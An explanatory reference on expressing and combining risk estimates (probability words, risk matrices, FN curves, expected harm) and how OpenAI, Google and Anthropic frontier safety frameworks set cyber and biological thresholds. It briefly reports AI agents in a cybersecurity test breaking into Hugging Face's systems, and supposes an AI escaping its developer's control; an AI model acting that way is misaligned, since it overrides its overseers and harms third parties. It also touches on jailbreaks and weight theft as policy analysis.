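Even a label that describes a probability can mislead, because people attach different numbers to the same word. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

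The best-known experiments on this problem use reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its probability words official meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the official table of meanings, and others saw a numerical range printed next to each probability word.

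People tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less certain and "very unlikely" as more probable. They still misread the terms when they had the table, but their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentence itself gave the range.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson, 2014) repeated the comparison with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. People's estimates were again too close to 50%, and printing the ranges again helped. Because the results were consistent across languages, a few badly chosen English words are unlikely to explain them.

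The results probably apply to AI companies' reports too, which also use words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" for important judgements. The problem may well be worse in those reports, since the climate panel at least publishes a table defining its terms. Institutions that define their terms also disagree with one another. US intelligence agencies now use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%, so a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to them but only "unlikely" to the climate panel.

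Printing a range beside each word is an easy remedy, but for catastrophes the range has to be narrower than the climate panel's. The panel's "very unlikely (less than 10%)" covers both a 9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. If the event would kill 3 million people, the expected deaths are 270,000 in the first case and 3 in the second. The UK register's lower bands are more useful here because they separate a 1–5% chance from a 0.2–1% chance.

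A probability range is also ambiguous without a stated event and period. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Some thought it would rain for 30% of the day, and others thought it would rain over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. A developer that published "less than 1%" could cause similar confusion if it didn't say whether this was per year or per model. If a company releases five models a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

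## What happens when the three are combined into one rating?

Two common rules for rating risks combine the same facts differently, so a hazard that kills 5 million people once in 100,000 years ranks first under one and joint last under the other.

Every rule needs a measure of a harm's size. The examples below measure it in deaths, so intensity stays the same and only breadth and likelihood vary.

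### Five rules

In these formulas, N is the number of people an event kills and f is how many times a year it is expected to happen.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected harm | Add up f × N for every event the hazard could cause |
| Risk matrix | Convert f and N into scores and look up the rating on a grid. Often the rating is likelihood score × impact score |
| Harm threshold, then likelihood | If N is below a minimum, leave the hazard out. Otherwise, judge whether f is acceptable |
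| Worst score | Take the highest of the scores for deaths, economic damage and any other dimension |
| Frequency-number curve | For every N, events that kill N or more people may happen at most C ÷ Nᵃ times a year, where C and a are constants the regulator chooses |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and California's SB 53 roughly follow the third rule, but express likelihood in words. The UK's National Risk Register combines two rules by basing the impact score mainly on the most severe consequences and then plotting that score on a matrix.

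The EU code lets developers choose how to express their risk estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have little specific guidance on how to make such estimates useful for decisions while still showing the uncertainty.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

Suppose a regulator uses this five-by-five matrix, in which each step is roughly a factor of ten. A value on a boundary goes in the higher band.

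| Score | Yearly chance | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1–9 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10–99 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100–999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000–9,999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 or more | 10,000 or more |

The scores are ranks, not amounts. An impact of 4 is about a hundred times as bad as an impact of 2, but multiplication treats it as twice as bad. Three hazards show the effect:

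| Hazard | Expected deaths a year | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 0.1 | 1, 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths | 0.1 | 3, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths | 0.01 | 2, 3 | 6 | 5 |

The first two hazards have equal expected harm but score 5 and 9. The third has a tenth of the first one's expected harm but a higher score.

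Adding the scores puts these three in the right order, for the same reason that adding points makes sense in Anthropic's jailbreak ratings. This works only if the steps on both scales are the same size. For example, the UK's likelihood bands rise by a factor of five, so its impact bands would have to rise by the same factor.

Multiplying the scores favours hazards in the middle of both scales, because 3 × 3 is larger than 1 × 5. It therefore underrates rare catastrophes, the main concern of frontier safety frameworks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods.

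### What Cox showed about risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) notes that risk matrices were popular in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

One of Cox's criticisms is that risk matrices have poor resolution. The matrix above puts a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths in the same cell as an almost 1 in 100 chance of 999 deaths, even though the second has nearly 100 times the expected harm. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, according to a summary of Cox's paper by Talbot, who writes about risk management.

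A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. When likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that deadlier hazards tend to be rarer, it can do worse than random ordering. Suppose a simpler matrix splits likelihood at 50% and impact at 50 deaths. A hazard that is high on one scale and low on the other gets a medium rating.

| Hazard | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of 10 deaths | 6.5 | Medium |
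| 40% chance of 35 deaths | 14 | Low |
| 10% chance of 65 deaths | 6.5 | Medium |

The hazard with the low rating has more than twice the expected deaths of either of the others. If the percentage chance and the number of deaths always add up to 75, as they do here, every low-rated hazard has more expected deaths than every medium-rated one. Using the matrix to compare a low-rated hazard with a medium-rated one would then always give the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin.

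#### The only consistent colouring

Cox then worked out how to colour a matrix green, yellow and red without the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through the proof, explains three requirements:

- **Weak consistency:** every red hazard has more expected harm than every green one.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and impact cannot move a hazard straight from green to red.
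- **Consistent colouring:** hazards with equal expected harm get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Weak consistency already rules out red and green cells that share an edge. If they met at 50 deaths, a 90% chance of 49 deaths would be green and a 60% chance of 51 deaths would be red, even though the first has 44 expected deaths and the second has 31.

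Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three requirements. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact is green, the cell that is highest on both is red, and the rest are yellow. A four-by-four grid also has only one scheme, with four red cells in the corner where likelihood and impact are highest.

As a result, the least likely hazards have to be green even when their impact is as high as possible, which is awkward for catastrophes. The lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, so it includes disasters that are practically impossible and have almost no expected harm. But it could also include hazard C from the start of this reference, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people. C would then be green despite having 50 expected deaths a year.

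Many matrices don't meet even these requirements. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

#### Replies from defenders

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when their users are inexperienced or biased, but values them because they present complicated information concisely and produce timely results in workshops. Talbot also argues that Cox's criticisms apply to poorly designed matrices, and that people rarely use two-by-two grids in practice. This is a fair reply to the coin-toss example. More bands do help, but they don't remove the problem, because the highest and lowest bands each still have to group very different hazards together.

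Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's warning about negative correlation using the risk of infection from blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem in theory but found that it had limited practical scope, and concluded against abandoning risk matrices altogether. The result is encouraging for risks with good records, but assessors of AI catastrophes have no comparable data for checking whether they have chosen the right band.

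Another defence is to keep the grid but stop multiplying. In a comment on Eight to Late's post, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight programme that defines each of five levels in specific engineering terms and has a risk board look up the cell. This avoids the error of multiplying ranks, but two very different hazards can still end up in the same cell.

A matrix seems most useful for starting a discussion, because two experts who put the same hazard in different cells will notice that they disagree. It is much less useful for choosing between safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources.

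### How a frequency-number curve works

A frequency-number curve, or FN curve, shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. To decide whether an industrial site is too dangerous, a regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and check whether the site's curve goes above it anywhere.

The best-known British limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000.

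HSE based its criteria on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there, after improvements, to be "just tolerable", so the limit reflects a political decision about one place. HSE calls the criteria guidelines and warns that they may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Exceeding the limit does not automatically close a site. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, reported for HSE that about 50 of the UK's 1,400 major hazard sites were over it.

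The 50-death limit alone would allow hazard C. C's yearly chance of killing 50 or more people is 1 in 100,000, one-twentieth of the limit, even though it would kill 5 million if it occurred. A regulator therefore needs limits for other numbers of deaths too.

#### What the slope means

The usual way to extend the limit is to draw a straight line through the 50-death point on a graph where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase. The line's slope determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

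- With a slope of −1, the limit is (1/5,000 × 50) ÷ N = 0.01/N.
- With a slope of −2, the limit is (1/5,000 × 50²) ÷ N² = 0.5/N².

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million or more | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

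On a line with a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on such a line. For a hazard that always kills the same number of people, the limit is therefore 0.01 expected deaths a year.

With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. The steeper slope gives large disasters more weight than their death tolls alone would. But for accidents with fewer than 50 deaths, it is more lenient than the shallower line, and would allow a site to kill one person every two years. HSE's separate limits on the risk to any individual could still rule that out.

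HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major accident hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1.

#### An objection to the curve

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. One reason is that a site fails if its curve crosses the line at a single point, however safe it is otherwise.

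Suppose the only dangerous accident at one site has a 1 in 4,500 chance each year of killing 50 people. The site has 0.011 expected deaths a year and fails because its curve goes above the slope −1 line. Suppose a second site could have many kinds of accident, and its curve stays just under the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000. It passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075 a year, nearly seven times as many.

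Evans and Verlander would instead minimise "expected disutility", or average harm. A regulator could still give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, but would add up the harm from every possible accident before judging the site.

### Four hazards under the five rules

Hazards A, B and C each cause an expected 50 deaths a year. A is a 1% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths, B is 50 accidents a year that each kill one person, and C is a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 5 million deaths. Hazard D is a 50% yearly chance of a single incident that kills 40 people, or 20 expected deaths a year.

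The table uses the five-by-five matrix from earlier, a harm threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, and HSE's limit with both slopes.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Highest priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | A, B and C tie |
| Matrix, scores multiplied | 4 × 4 = 16 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | A |
| Harm threshold, then likelihood | Counts | Left out | Counts | Left out | A or C, depending on the judgement |
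| Worst impact score | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | C |
| Times over the FN limit, slope −1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | A, B and C tie |
| Times over the FN limit, slope −2 | 500,000 | 100 | 500 million | 1,600 | C |

On the matrix, D scores twice as high as B or C, even though it has less than half as many expected deaths as either. Adding the scores doesn't fix this, because D still gets 7 while B and C each get 6. The problem is the top bands, which give C the same impact score as a disaster that kills 10,000 people and B the same likelihood score as an accident that happens once a decade.

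B's score also depends on how the assessor groups the accidents. If the assessor treated them as one yearly toll of 50 deaths, B would score 5 × 2 = 10, the same as D.

The harm threshold leaves out D, which would kill about 200 people in a typical decade, or about 20 a year. It would include a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 5,000 deaths, although that causes 0.005 expected deaths a year, 1/4,000 as many as D.

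The worst-score rule puts C first because it ignores likelihood. O'Donnell identifies the same weakness in a measure that rates a site by the largest number of people one accident could kill. Adding likelihood as another dimension would not fix this, because B, C and D would then all have a worst score of 5.

All four hazards are far over the FN limits, as expected, because HSE designed its figure for a single industrial site. Comparing the hazards with each other is more informative. With a slope of −1, they rank in the same order as they do by expected deaths. With a slope of −2, C is 5 million times as far over the limit as B, even though both have the same expected deaths.

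### Should a large disaster count for more than its deaths?

A slope of −2 in effect multiplies an accident's frequency by the square of its deaths. One accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill ten people each, which together kill 1,000. If a government using this weighting could prevent either the large accident or 50 of the small ones, it would prevent the large one and save 100 people instead of 500.

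A person who dies in a small accident loses as much as a person who dies in a large one. This is a strong reason to reject such a steep slope, at least for ordinary accidents.

Opponents of aversion can also point to evidence that the public doesn't share it. In a rail industry study, *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) analysed a survey in which 1,033 people compared deaths in large accidents with deaths in separate ones. The median respondent valued preventing either kind of death equally. On average, people gave a death in a multiple-fatality accident 1.28 times the weight of a separate death if the cause was a signal failure, and 1.12 times if it was a tunnel fire. A slope of −2 would give each death in an accident that kills ten people ten times the weight.

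O'Donnell describes a literature review that found little evidence that people are averse to multiple deaths as such. A later report for the same HSE project found some qualitative support for considering this aversion in decisions, but concluded that opinion was, on balance, against including it in numerical risk estimates. After research questioned doing so, HSE made expected deaths its preferred measure.

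Giving extra weight to large accidents can also encourage property developers to split up their plans, a tactic O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". If a developer proposes homes for 100 people beside a chemical plant, the squared weight is 100² = 10,000. If the developer splits the plan into two applications for 50 people each, the total weight is 2 × 50² = 5,000, although the same 100 people would be at risk.

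#### The case for aversion

Supporters can reply that averages leave out society's particular concern about catastrophes. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance from the regulator's solicitor that decisions about safety spending should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE also argues that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, whereas society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

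O'Donnell found better evidence that people want more prevention when an accident seems to signal further danger, or when a business or government may be responsible. Both could well be true of an AI disaster, but neither depends directly on the number of deaths. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed three people, this could reasonably cause more alarm than a coach crash that killed 50, yet a steeper slope would give the AI accident less weight.

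The evidence against aversion mostly concerns accidents such as train crashes and chemical leaks. We can infer much less from it about an event that could kill 5 million people and bring down a government. For harms on that scale, it is probably most sensible to include knock-on deaths, such as those from wrecked hospitals, in the expected total and to state any further aversion separately. Readers could then see how much of the ranking depends on it.

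### When the probability is tiny and uncertain

With a slope of −2, the limit for a disaster that kills 5 million people is 1 in 50 trillion a year. No developer could gather evidence that an AI catastrophe is that unlikely, so the limit would effectively ban any activity that might cause one. Anyone who wants such a ban should argue for it directly, because expressing it as a tiny probability makes it look like a measurement.

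Even a careful calculation may be less reliable than it looks. Suppose analysts calculate that a disaster has a 1 in 1 billion chance of happening each year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The possible mistake alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000), which is 100 times the calculated risk.

Expected harm has a different weakness, which is that the most pessimistic estimate can dominate it. Suppose three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of hazard C at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Averaging their estimates gives about 1,700 expected deaths a year, and the third expert's estimate accounts for 99% of that. Without it, the figure would fall to about 25.

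Some regulators ignore risks that fall below a small cut-off. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes these "de minimis" rules as widespread in US risk regulation. They save officials from having to address every imaginable disaster, but the result can depend on how finely an analyst divides the risks. For example, a cut-off of 1 in 1 million would exclude 1,000 separate threats that each have a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, even though the yearly chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000.

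A likelihood cut-off also applies regardless of the size of the harm. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would exclude hazard C, which has 50 expected deaths a year, but keep a hazard with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a single death.

### A harm threshold does not limit risk by itself

A company that counts only disasters with at least 1,000 deaths has decided which disasters matter, but not how often it would accept one. A disaster that kills 1,000 people meets the threshold whether its yearly chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. To limit risk, the company would also need to set the highest yearly chance it would accept.

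Aviation has limits of this kind. In the US, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. By contrast, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm without considering how likely that was. They note that ignoring likelihood can make a company too strict, for example if attackers have no access to the model. It could also make a company too lenient if thousands of people were likely to try an attack.

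A company could not simply copy a frequency from another industry, because existing limits differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite UK limits on transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the unacceptable level is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

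The company would also have to decide whether its limit applied to each model or to all of them together. If each of the UK's 1,400 major hazard sites had exactly the 1 in 5,000 annual risk that HSE allows, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen somewhere in the country about every three and a half years on average. A limit for each AI model would likewise leave the total risk uncapped, and that total could keep growing as companies released more models.

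Even an imperfect limit would make a company's choices easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that companies without an explicit risk tolerance still set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that an implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. If a company published a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and later changed it to 1 in 10,000, anyone could see that it had decided to accept ten times the risk.

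## Which capabilities trigger safeguards under different rules?

OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards during development if a model can break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Google's rules on misuse of the same ability apply when Google releases a model outside the company, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. These differences come mostly from which abilities each company lists and when its rules apply, and much less from how it defines a catastrophe. The size of the harm matters more for biological weapons, because it is part of one of Anthropic's thresholds.

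### How OpenAI handled Astra

By August 2026, two events had led OpenAI to slow down. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Tests also suggested that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels for cybersecurity, called Critical.

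OpenAI announced its concern about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The pauses had different causes, and none of them stopped all work on Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its research systems |
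| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said its framework would change |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

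Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not describe that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

OpenAI met the condition by specifying safeguards for Astra itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for the model's weights, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, staff who can stop dangerous work, and alignment tests that a version must pass before employees can use it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a longer internal report, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for release.

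It is less clear that OpenAI halted development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" work on the model until it had the right safeguards. Work that already met the new security rules continued. In OpenAI's defence, it had not concluded by 7 August that Astra was Critical. For a model only forecast to reach that level, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development, and it announced some the same day.

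A list of measures for one model is arguably not a standard. OpenAI's framework has an appendix on what High safeguards involve, but its August and September announcements contain no equivalent for Critical, so outsiders can't tell which of Astra's safeguards the next Critical model must have. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra under the 2025 version.

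OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its rule, to have strong safeguards in place before going further. But it wrote the requirements while deciding whether the model met them, which publishing a framework in advance should prevent.

### How much did the test results matter?

OpenAI had used the same framework to rate Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, so comparing the two models shows what changed while the rules stayed the same. The first two rows below come from tests by Irregular, an AI security company, and the third comes from a test OpenAI designed.

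| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own first-layer defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

OpenAI's experts also watched Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into both. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to break into the official release.

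These results alone don't settle whether Astra is Critical. To be Critical, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a simple instruction. Two laboratory successes are impressive but don't amount to "many", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the successes would generalise. Calling Astra Critical seems reasonable given what it had done without help.

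Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI added two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI defined severe harm the same way for all these models, so it must have treated them differently because of its view of their capabilities.

The definition may also have had little influence on the threats OpenAI studied. One of the catastrophes it considered for Astra was a major intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $10 billion loss would fit that description, but even on the lowest reading, OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm is $200 billion, 20 times as much.

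### The same ability at Google and Anthropic

In October 2026 Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests of safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. The tests suggest that Google took seriously the possibility of dangerous abilities in those two areas, but they don't by themselves show that the model had reached a critical level, since a company can test safeguards before it needs them.

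Google assessed the model's weapons abilities against its tracked and critical levels, but its framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks. A model just below Google's critical level for cyberattacks therefore triggers no intermediate requirement, whereas OpenAI already requires safeguards before release at its High level.

The scaling policy from Anthropic is the odd one out, because its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

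| Policy | Cyber thresholds | When they require safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Before release for High, with security controls during development. During development for Critical |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | One critical level | Before release outside the company |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None | No cyber trigger |

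Anthropic has nevertheless restricted access to its Mythos models. Its scaling policy may be part of the reason, because the policy's protections against known biological weapons include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. Those controls could explain limits on biological work, but not limits on hacking.

An older version of Anthropic's scaling policy comes closer to covering the cyber restrictions on Mythos. In May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed continuing assessment and said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities, but it did not commit to either. Its separate compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, so legal duties are another possible basis for the restrictions. Anthropic appears to have chosen them without a threshold in its scaling policy requiring them.

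#### Would a different definition of harm have changed this?

Different definitions of large-scale harm might explain the missing row. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it might not destabilise global systems, which is one of Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe.

The dates are evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic also had no cyber threshold in May 2025, nine months before the rewrite that began the current series of policies. Anthropic explained at the time that it did not know where to set the threshold or what safeguards should follow. It added that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because similar abilities could help defenders.

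Swapping the two companies' definitions would probably change little. If Anthropic adopted OpenAI's figures, its table would still have no cyber row. OpenAI could keep its Critical level unchanged under Anthropic's definition by arguing that hacking military systems might destabilise the world.

The timing of safeguards matters more. OpenAI considers two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second can happen before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A rule that applies only at release would be too late to prevent it, although Google's separate rules on misalignment may cover part of this risk.

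### Biological weapons: more attacks or worse ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic attach different safeguards to helping novices with known agents than to helping experts with new ones. The first mainly makes an attack more likely, and the second mainly makes it deadlier.

| | Novices and known agents | Experts and new agents |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly rises | Likelihood | Severity |
| OpenAI's framework | Misuse safeguards before release and security controls | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified, and contribute to pandemic preparedness |
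| Anthropic's own plan | Filters, controlled access, tests for jailbreaks and security controls | Protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection and response |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry | Stop opportunistic theft of model weights | Stop well-funded and well-staffed groups from stealing or misusing the model |

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. The company's safeguards for High biology capability are based on the assumption that a novice would need repeated, tailored help across many steps. It is therefore less concerned about one dangerous answer getting past a filter than about a long series of them.

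Suppose each dangerous request has an independent 80% chance of getting past the safeguards, and nobody can retry. A novice who needs 30 successful answers has a 0.8³⁰ = 0.12% chance of getting them all. An expert who needs only three has a 0.8³ = 51% chance. The same safeguards could therefore work well against novices but badly against experts. Real attackers can retry, though each attempt risks a ban.

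Filters reduce only the likelihood of an attack. Early detection and pandemic preparedness can reduce its breadth, because doctors who recognise an outbreak sooner can stop more people from catching the disease. If better detection reduced the deaths in a possible attack from 4 million to 2 million, it would reduce expected harm as much as a filter that halved the chance of the attack. Better detection would also reduce the harm from attackers who used another company's model, or no model at all.

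No AI company can build a public health system, which may be why the policies describe these measures as contributions and advice. They are also harder to check than a filter, which an outside tester can try to get past. It is difficult to judge whether a company has advised governments well enough to make a more dangerous model acceptable.

#### How Anthropic changed its second threshold

Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The July update did not change this threshold. The table compares the current wording with the closest threshold Anthropic had in May 2025. Some of the differences may date from the policy's complete rewrite in February 2026.

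| | May 2025 | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs |
| What help counts | Substantial help, such as new designs, faster work or much lower technical barriers | Replacing a scarce specialist throughout the design and use of a weapon |
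| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Size of harm | Not stated in the threshold | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

Under the 2025 wording, a model could reach the threshold by greatly speeding up a state's existing weapons programme. The current wording also requires that the model could substitute for the expert, by which Anthropic means a specialist with skills that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic compares the team's abilities with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023.

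The change makes sense if the shortage of experts prevents most attacks. A well-funded group may still fail to recruit one of those few hundred people, and a model that could replace that expert would remove the obstacle. The current wording also covers non-state groups, which the older wording did not mention. The disadvantage is that a model can do a great deal of harm without completely replacing an expert. If it did 80% of the expert's work, an ordinary scientist might manage the rest.

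#### What the comparison with COVID-19 excludes

Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 sets a very high minimum for severity. An engineered disease that killed 50,000 people would be one of the worst attacks in history, but far less deadly than COVID-19, which killed millions. A model that helped experts create such a disease, but gave novices little help, might reach neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

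A likelihood estimate could not reverse its exclusion. A disease that kills 50,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of occurring causes 50 expected deaths a year. A disease that kills 5 million and has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance causes the same number, but only this second disease clearly meets the comparison.

The comparison may also exclude nearly all chemical weapons, even though the threshold names them. A chemical attack doesn't spread from person to person, so it would be very hard for one to match the consequences of a pandemic.

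"Consequences" could include more than deaths. COVID-19 also closed schools and businesses around the world. A new disease that killed 20,000 people but led to a year of similar closures might therefore count. Anthropic does not say which consequences it would compare, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about such a case.

The definition of harm can change which models trigger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level for biology sets no minimum death toll beyond the thousands of deaths in the company's general definition of severe harm. A model that could help an expert kill 50,000 people might reach OpenAI's Critical level but fall below Anthropic's second weapons threshold.

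### Who could attack, and who could be hurt?

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard that protects the weights of models that can help novices with weapons. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard covers, and it extended that exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It defines sophisticated insider risk as coming from people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. It still promised to guard against employees without such access. The change reduced the number of attackers covered, which is easy to confuse with the number of victims.

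Anthropic was most worried about a model without safeguards empowering large numbers of people. It thought a widely effective jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic concluded that employees did not significantly affect the level of risk.

Suppose a successful attack would kill 50,000 people, whoever carried it out. If a public jailbreak gave 5,000 would-be attackers a 1 in 100,000 chance each of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.05. If 20 employees could steal the model and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it successfully, the expected number would be 0.002, which is 25 times lower. The small number of insiders lowers the likelihood of an attack but does not affect its breadth.

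The argument about likelihood therefore holds as long as the insider doesn't share the model. If an employee published the weights, everyone who downloaded them would gain the model's capabilities, so there could be many more possible attackers than possible thieves. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak, but it could not take back the copies.

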